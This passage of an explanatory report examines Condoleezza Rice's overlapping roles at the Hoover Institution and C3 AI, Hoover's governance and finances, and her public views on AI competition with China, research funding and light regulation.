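Siebel sits on Hoover's Board of Overseers, and one of Hoover's senior fellowships is named after him, according to the Hoover Institution's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). C3 AI's website confusingly calls him "a director of the Hoover Institution," though Hoover's only director is Rice. The list of overseers also includes Michael McCaffery, C3 AI's lead independent director and a managing director of Makena, and a Kenneth Goldman who appears to be the chair of C3 AI's audit committee.

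Rice and Siebel therefore each had some influence over an institution that mattered to the other. Siebel controlled about 51 percent of C3 AI's shareholder votes in August 2025, enough to choose the directors who received the $350,000 a year in options. Rice ran a research center that he supported and helped oversee.

C3 AI's board classed Rice as independent, but a director can have ties to the company and still qualify. The stock exchange's test is whether a director has a material relationship with the company, and a friendship with its founder does not necessarily count as one. In 2025 the board also classed KR Sridhar as independent, although C3 AI had earned about $1.6 million that year from Bloom Energy, the company he runs.

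Neither proxy statement lists a transaction between C3 AI and either Rice or Hoover. But the disclosure rules cover only deals above $120,000 that involve the company, so they would not normally apply to a donation Siebel made with his own money. C3 AI's audit committee reviews company deals of this kind. Its three members in 2026 were McCaffery, Goldman and Richard Levin, a former president of Yale whose son Jonathan is president of Stanford. If a deal with Hoover had come up, probably none of them would have looked like an outsider.

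None of this is evidence that Siebel's money changed Hoover's research or that Rice did C3 AI any favors. Rice joined C3 AI's board more than ten years before she became Hoover's director, which makes it less likely that Siebel gave her the seat to gain influence at Hoover.

In early 2026, Rice interviewed Siebel at C3 AI's headquarters for *Only in America*, a Hoover Institution video series. Nobody told viewers that she was a C3 AI director and held options on half a million of its shares. Rice said she and Siebel had been friends for many years, appears to have thanked him for supporting Hoover, and asked about C3 AI's products for state and local governments. He replied that AI could deliver better public benefits at a fraction of the cost. Rice was also publicly arguing for light regulation of AI during these years. She would probably have held that view without the options, but her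 audience had a reason to know about them.

### How Hoover works and who pays for it

In January 2020, Stanford's then president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, announced that Rice would become Hoover's director, and she succeeded Thomas Gilligan on September 1. John Taylor, an economist and Hoover senior fellow, had chaired the search committee, according to Stanford University's *Condoleezza Rice to lead Stanford's Hoover Institution*. Tom Stephenson, whose name is on the fellowship Rice has held since 2009, chaired the Board of Overseers at the time.

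Herbert Hoover founded the institution in 1919 as a library on war and its causes. It is part of Stanford, and its director answers to the university's president. But a 1959 resolution of Stanford's trustees gave it unusual independence, and it appoints many of its fellows without involving a university department. Its overseers, who are mostly business people and donors, advise the director and help raise money. They include Rupert Murdoch, Rebekah Mercer and Harlan Crow, all prominent in conservative politics or media, along with Silicon Valley investors such as Mary Meeker and Douglas Leone.

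Hoover's operating revenue in the fiscal year that ended in August 2025 was $111.4 million:

| Source | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts available to spend | 54.0 | 49% |
| Payout from the endowment | 47.4 | 43% |
| Support from Stanford | 5.0 | 4% |
| Sponsored research and other income | 5.0 | 4% |

Stanford provides a small share of Hoover's money, which goes to the library and archives and to utilities. The university also has control over Hoover's finances because its investment company manages the endowment and its trustees set the target for how much Hoover can draw each year, currently 5.25 percent. Donors have control too, having restricted $559 million of Hoover's $641 million in permanent endowment to particular purposes.

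### The argument with the faculty

Stanford professors had complained about Hoover for decades. In the 1980s many of them fought a plan to put Reagan's presidential library on campus, together with a policy center that Hoover would run. The argument started again within weeks of Rice's arrival because of Scott Atlas, who was advising Trump on the COVID-19 pandemic. Atlas was a Hoover fellow and former head of neuroradiology at Stanford's medical school. In September 2020 about 100 Stanford doctors and scientists signed a letter accusing him of misrepresenting the science.

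In November, after Michigan tightened its restrictions, Atlas wrote on Twitter that people should "rise up." The Faculty Senate voted by a large majority to condemn his conduct. Rice told the senators that his tweet went beyond what was appropriate for someone in his position. Atlas resigned from the White House at the end of the month but remained a fellow at Hoover.

In February 2021, four professors broadened the complaint beyond Atlas by asking the senate to create a committee on Hoover's relationship with Stanford. They argued that some fellows were using the university's name to give authority to false or partisan claims about the 2020 election as well as the pandemic. They also thought that a center with a political mission and its own appointment process did not belong in a university devoted to open inquiry.

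Rice replied that Hoover's fellows had the same academic freedom as everyone else at Stanford and spoke only for themselves. She denied that Hoover was partisan and said she wanted it to work more closely with the rest of the university. The senate did not set up the committee, but asked Rice and Stanford's provost, Persis Drell, to find ways of bringing Hoover and the campus together and to report back.

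Academic freedom is a good reason not to punish a fellow for an opinion, and Rice was right to defend it while criticizing what Atlas wrote. But it is a weaker answer to the complaint about Hoover's mission. On Rice's first day as director, the Hoover Institution announced that she wanted it to produce data-based policy and be a leader in "articulating free market principles." A scholar can do both, but if a center commits to those principles in advance, people may ask what it will do when the data contradict them.

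### Hoover since the dispute

Hoover's connections with the campus now look fairly strong. Its fellows taught more than 100 Stanford courses in 2024–25, according to the Hoover Institution, and Rice teaches one on history and statecraft with the historian Stephen Kotkin. Twelve fellows taught courses for a university civics program, and four sit on its steering committee. Hoover also recruited students to work on 50 of its projects and runs technology programs with Stanford's engineers. Without comparable figures for 2020, it is unclear how much of this is new. Even if fellows are teaching more, that doesn't settle who should judge Hoover's appointments, which was the harder part of the critics' case.

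Hoover's spending, excluding buildings, roughly doubled from about $64 million in Rice's first fiscal year as director to $130 million in 2024–25. The pandemic probably held down the first figure, and inflation accounts for some of the increase. The endowment grew from $760 million to $921 million over the same period because of new gifts and strong markets. Hoover also finished a new campus building named after George Shultz, Rice's old patron. In late 2024 it bought a building four blocks from the White House, which it expects to open in late 2027.

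Hoover's spending has grown faster than the money available for it. In 2024–25 it spent almost $19 million more than its operating revenue and took $18.3 million from its unrestricted reserves. Hoover says donors had restricted too much of their giving to particular purposes, leaving too little for general costs. About $115 million of the reserves remained, so the situation is not yet dangerous. But part of that money came from a review that found older funds Hoover was free to spend, and it cannot count on finding more. Hoover now plans to tie further growth to programs that already have funding, which is close to how Rice budgeted as provost.

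Rice completed five years as Hoover's director on September 1, 2025, and the institution still listed her in the post on that date. Stanford does not seem to have publicized a reappointment. Its 2020 announcement set no length for her term, so she may not have needed reappointment.

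## How did emerging technology become a theme of Rice's work, and what does Rice say about AI?

### Censorship, companies and George Shultz

Rice's first notable decision about technology was to create the Global Internet Freedom Task Force on February 14, 2006, four weeks after her Georgetown speech on transformational diplomacy. Its members were State Department officials who reported to her through two under secretaries. The State Department's *Secretary of State Establishes New Global Internet Freedom Task Force* (2006) lists its three subjects: how governments block political content and how this affects American companies, how governments track dissidents, and attempts to change how the internet is run in order to restrict information.

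The next day, executives from Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Cisco had to defend their business in China at a House hearing. In *The Internet in China*, Keith (2006) cited Rice's announcement on behalf of the State Department, so Rice had probably timed it for the hearing.

By December the group had a plan, which the State Department's *Global Internet Freedom Task Force (GIFT) Strategy* (2006) describes. Embassies would report incidents more often, the department would protest to the governments responsible, and American aid would bring more people online. The department offered $500,000 in grants for ways to fight censorship, far less than the more than $250 million the government had spent since 2004 on telecommunications and internet access in developing countries.

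Rice returned to technology through business. In *Political Risk* (2018), she and Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, advise companies on how politics could hurt them. They argue that the danger has grown, partly because of technology. A low-budget documentary about killer whales did lasting damage to the theme park company SeaWorld, and cyberattacks are one of the book's ten types of political risk. Rice and Zegart tell managers to accept that they will not foresee everything and to rehearse their response. In 2026, Rice gave the government similar advice about AI.

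George Shultz took up emerging technology at Hoover before Rice did. In 2018, at 97, he started Governance in an Emerging New World, a project on how governments should handle AI, new weapons, aging populations and migration. He and James Timbie, a former State Department arms control adviser, collected the results in *A Hinge of History* (2020). Shultz died in February 2021, five months after Rice became director.

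Rice's next project was in her home state, where Governor Kay Ivey set up the Alabama Innovation Commission in 2020 to work out how the state could attract and keep technology businesses. Rice joined its advisory council, and Hoover contributed policy proposals to the work, which led to a report in 2021. The project was more about economic development than foreign policy, but it may have influenced how she argues for research funding, where she likes to name the University of Alabama at Birmingham alongside Stanford and MIT.

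### How the Stanford Emerging Technology Review works

In 2023 Rice and colleagues launched the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR), which explains ten fields to policymakers, including AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, robotics and space. According to Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more*, it began with lunches for professors who wanted outsiders to understand their work, followed by a dinner at Rice's house. That December she told reporters that scientists and policy experts of an earlier generation had been brought together to deal with the dangers of nuclear weapons, and that the new technologies called for the same "teaming." Rice had seen such collaboration firsthand in the arms control program that brought her to Stanford.

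The comparison works for the method, but less well for who has the knowledge. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and employed or paid most of the scientists who understood them, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems. Rice recognizes the problem, and said on a Stanford Engineering podcast, *The future of emerging technologies*, that universities were having trouble matching companies' pay and computing power. A Stanford professor can explain how a language model works, but may know little about one that a company hasn't released.

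SETR is a partnership between Hoover, Stanford's School of Engineering and its Institute for Human-Centered AI. Rice co-chairs it with Zegart and Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering. According to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), the third annual edition, tenured faculty lead the review of their own field and present it at seminars to colleagues from other fields. Postdoctoral scholars and undergraduates interview professors and draft background material. Social scientists help make the results readable for nonexperts.

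The chapter on each field begins with the basics of the technology, moves on to recent advances and likely developments, and ends with policy questions. A final chapter looks at effects across all ten fields, such as those on economic growth and national security. It also warns against "frontier bias," the assumption that only the most advanced technology can change the world.

SETR makes no policy recommendations. Rice, Widom and Zegart write that Washington is "littered with" forgotten recommendations, and that they want to produce a reference work for successive governments to use. Contributors may still campaign for policies under their own names. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), Rice said at the launch of the 2026 edition in the US Capitol on January 28 that a better understanding of the technologies would lead to better policy.

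Besides publishing its report, SETR briefs officials and runs multi-day courses for congressional staff, because John Hennessy, a former Stanford president, had warned the organizers that an annual publication would be too slow. SETR belongs to Hoover's Technology Policy Accelerator, a research program on technology and geopolitics. Hoover has since added a Tech Futures Lab to its research teams.

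It is hard to tell whether any of this has improved legislation. Policymakers in Washington have become more interested, but mostly in AI, which is one of the ten fields. Widom said in January that about a third of the questions she got there used to be about AI, and that the share now seemed to be 95 percent. Rice has also complained about this focus on AI, because the fields depend on each other. For example, AI needs better chips and more energy, and it can speed up work on new materials.

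### The case for universities in the 2026 foreword

SETR's chapters avoid recommendations, but the foreword to the 2026 edition makes a clear argument. Rice, Widom and Zegart signed it together, so it shows what Rice was willing to endorse, though the wording may not be hers. They call the present a "hinge of history moment," an echo of Shultz's title.

They begin by claiming that it matters whether democracies or autocracies lead the world in innovation. Freedom helps research, they write, because scientists need to be able to criticize, admit failure, share results and work across borders without fear. The United States therefore has an advantage, but it needs allies and foreign talent to keep it.

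Companies develop products, but they rely on basic research, which investigates how things work without a foreseeable commercial use. Universities and national laboratories do this research. Much of it fails, but some proves useful decades later. AI grew out of university research on neural networks from about 50 years ago, and Google grew out of a federal grant to Stanford for work on digital libraries.

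Rice, Widom and Zegart argue that the United States is neglecting this source of its lead. Federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 percent in 2016. A 2022 law promised large increases for basic research, but the government later dropped them, and current budget proposals would cut funding further.

The two percentages oversimplify the decline. They cover all federal research and development, including weapons and spacecraft, and 1964 was close to the peak of spending on the Apollo moon program. The American economy also grew more than fourfold after inflation between 1964 and 2016, so this spending rose in real terms even though its share of the economy fell by almost two-thirds. The figures do support the narrower claim that research has become a much lower priority relative to what the country could afford.

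The comparison with China is more relevant because it concerns basic research. The United States still spends more on it, but China's spending is growing six times as fast and would overtake American spending by the end of the decade if both countries continued at their 2012–2024 rates. That is a large assumption, although the projection also leaves out the cuts the Trump administration has proposed. Rice, Widom and Zegart also say that China first passed the United States in contributions to a group of leading science journals in 2024. The article they cite came out in May 2023, so China must have pulled ahead earlier than they say.

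They do not expect private money to fill the gap, because investors reasonably want a return, usually soon. Industry is also drawing people and equipment away from universities. More than 70 percent of new AI PhDs from American universities took jobs in industry in 2022. In 2024 Princeton planned to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for research, while Meta planned to buy 350,000. They write that this will make it harder for outsiders to examine AI systems for weaknesses and dangers just as such checks become more important.

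This is a good case for public funding of basic research, but the people making it have a stake in that funding. Stanford receives a great deal of federal research money, and telling Congress in a foreword what will happen without more of it comes close to a recommendation.

Rice, Widom and Zegart accuse the Chinese Communist Party of spying, stealing intellectual property and exporting surveillance technology. But they also call scientific cooperation with China "essential" for reducing risks that both countries face, such as an AI-related disaster in the command of nuclear weapons or a conflict in space. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists worked together to prevent accidental nuclear war while their countries' missiles were aimed at each other's cities.

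### "Running fast and running hard"

When speaking for herself, Rice puts more weight on speed. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, she said at the Capitol Hill launch of its second edition in early 2025 that "running fast and running hard" was the best way to protect the country's economy and security. That February, she told Fox News that "we absolutely have to win this race," though she also advised caution about AI's possible downsides (*America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns*).

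In *The Perils of Isolationism*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Rice (2024) argued that the present is more dangerous than the Cold War, partly because China, unlike the Soviet Union, is deeply involved in the world economy. She described an "arms race" in AI, quantum computing, synthetic biology and other fields, and predicted that such technologies would become the most important source of national power. In her view, the United States can slow China's progress but not stop it, and so has to stay ahead.

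Rice prefers an American lead in AI mainly because of accountability. She expects mistakes wherever people develop AI. In a democracy, she told the podcast, Congress will hold hearings and journalists will investigate, whereas China would hide the problem, as she says it did with COVID-19. She gives this as one reason for wanting a "light touch" on regulation. In 2023 she accepted that regulation had a role, but warned against regulating too early and accepting limits that adversaries would ignore.

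The accountability argument is a strong reason to prefer democracies to autocracies as developers of AI. It is a weaker reason for light regulation, because hearings and news reports mostly come after the damage. They also depend on outsiders being able to find out what happened, and Rice signed a foreword saying that this is getting harder. Rules that make companies report accidents or open their systems to testing would strengthen the scrutiny she relies on.

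Rice is less hawkish about export controls, which restrict the sale of technology to other countries. She joked on the podcast that national security people love them because they have few other tools, then said the controls work only for a while against a country like China. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful AI model in January 2025 despite American limits on chip sales, security officials were astonished but, according to Rice, no computer scientist was.

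Rice would rather the rest of the world used American AI than Chinese AI. She said Chinese models are cheaper, need less energy, and are appearing in places that American models have not reached. She cites 5G mobile networks as a warning, because the United States persuaded close allies to keep out the Chinese company Huawei but left it much of the remaining market. She also wants to fix what she calls the "enabling race," meaning the old electricity grid, research funding and visas for talented students.

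Rice is comfortable with private companies leading AI development and doesn't want them to become arms of the government. She hopes they will pay for more university research and exchange staff with university laboratories. In schools, she would like AI to help teachers adapt lessons to each child. Her own students may use it, but she worries about those who let it do their thinking, and she would try to persuade rather than police them. Although she talks about speed, she also said that humans "still wanna be in charge."

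In the 2024 essay, Rice also worried that the United States and China lacked the procedures that help the American and Russian militaries avoid accidental clashes. She recalled April 2001, when a Chinese fighter hit an American reconnaissance plane and forced it to land on Hainan Island. For three days Washington could not reach China's senior leaders. Rice, then national security advisor, finally located her counterpart, who was visiting Argentina, and had the Argentines take a phone to him at a barbecue. The story supports the foreword's call for cooperation, but Rice applied its lesson to military accidents and did not propose similar arrangements for AI.

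### Is it a race?

*The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in AI, and it criticizes the Trump administration's 2025 action plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that no government or company racing for supremacy has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

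If they are right, Rice's language creates a false sense of urgency. A country that expects a single decisive moment will see every month of testing as bringing it closer to defeat, but it could accept some delay if it expected decades of competition, with each side leading in different areas.

The best reply is that being ahead can matter even if nobody ever wins. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security advisor, calls technology the central front of the rivalry with China. He compares the rivalry to the wars between Athens and Sparta, in which each side kept innovating to make its navy better than the other's. That contest had no finish line either, but a city with the worse fleet could still lose the war.

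Rice's proposals fit this version better than her slogans do. She said on the podcast that the frontier "keeps moving," and better power grids, basic research and immigration rules are investments for a long competition. The objection does more harm to her case for light regulation, which assumes that delay would be very damaging. It would be if AI became so good at improving itself that a small lead quickly grew into a large one. Rice has not made that argument in her main statements on the subject, and it would also be a reason to worry more about losing control.

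### Preparing for an event nobody foresaw

In a Stanford debate with the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman on October 19, 2026, Rice discussed what might go wrong and predicted that "something's going to happen that nobody foresaw" (Fallon, 2026, *Condoleezza Rice and journalist Thomas Friedman debate American militaristic foreign policy*). She advised the government to look at early warning systems, use intelligence to watch adversaries, and have a plan for managing the consequences.

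Friedman was waiting for what he called a "Goldilocks moment," an AI event big enough to make the United States and China agree to proper guardrails but too small to end the world. Rice also seemed to expect a shock before governments are ready for it, but she talked about detecting it and limiting the harm.

Neither position is very reassuring. Friedman's depends on the accident being the right size. Rice's is more practical because a government can build a warning system without China's agreement, but watching adversaries would not catch a failure inside an American company. Her advice also doesn't cover what the government should require of developers beforehand.

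Asked at the end about AI as a threat to human existence, Rice said people should "leave human agency in the equation." She said they still had choices that might prevent such an outcome and that it was "not inevitable." She did not dismiss the danger or say how likely it was. On October 23, she appeared with Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder who is now Alphabet's chief scientist, at a retreat for Hoover's supporters, according to the Hoover Institution's *Inside Hoover's 2026 Fall Retreat* (2026).

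Others at Hoover have written in more detail about warning and preparation. In May, *Strategic Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) examined how new technologies can overturn governments' assumptions. On December 2, Hoover published *Charting a Course through the Storm*, a report on how to rebuild public trust in the most advanced AI systems. Philip Zelikow, Rice's coauthor on German unification and a former director of the 9/11 Commission's staff, wrote it on behalf of a Hoover team. Rice is not named as an author.

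According to the Hoover Institution's *New Hoover Report Outlines a Near-Term Agenda to Rebuild Trust*, Zelikow thinks there is no time to wait for a formal system of federal regulation. He wants companies to sponsor an independent nonprofit institute that would collect the best engineering practices and share standards as they develop. It would cover more than the few leading developers, because he worries about the dangers companies and governments already face, especially in cyberspace, as well as future rogue models.

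Zelikow also wants the government to use the powers and money it already has. He thinks it should be more open about how it reviews AI systems before their release, and should set up a joint warning center that combines foreign and domestic information. Such a center could detect an American accident that monitoring only adversaries would miss.

The report is consistent with Rice's preference for moving quickly without waiting for new regulation, but its proposals would require more of companies than she usually does in public. Its weak point is the institute's independence, because the companies sponsoring the institute would also have the most to lose from strict standards. Much would therefore depend on who appoints its leaders and whether a sponsor could withdraw its money after an unwelcome finding.
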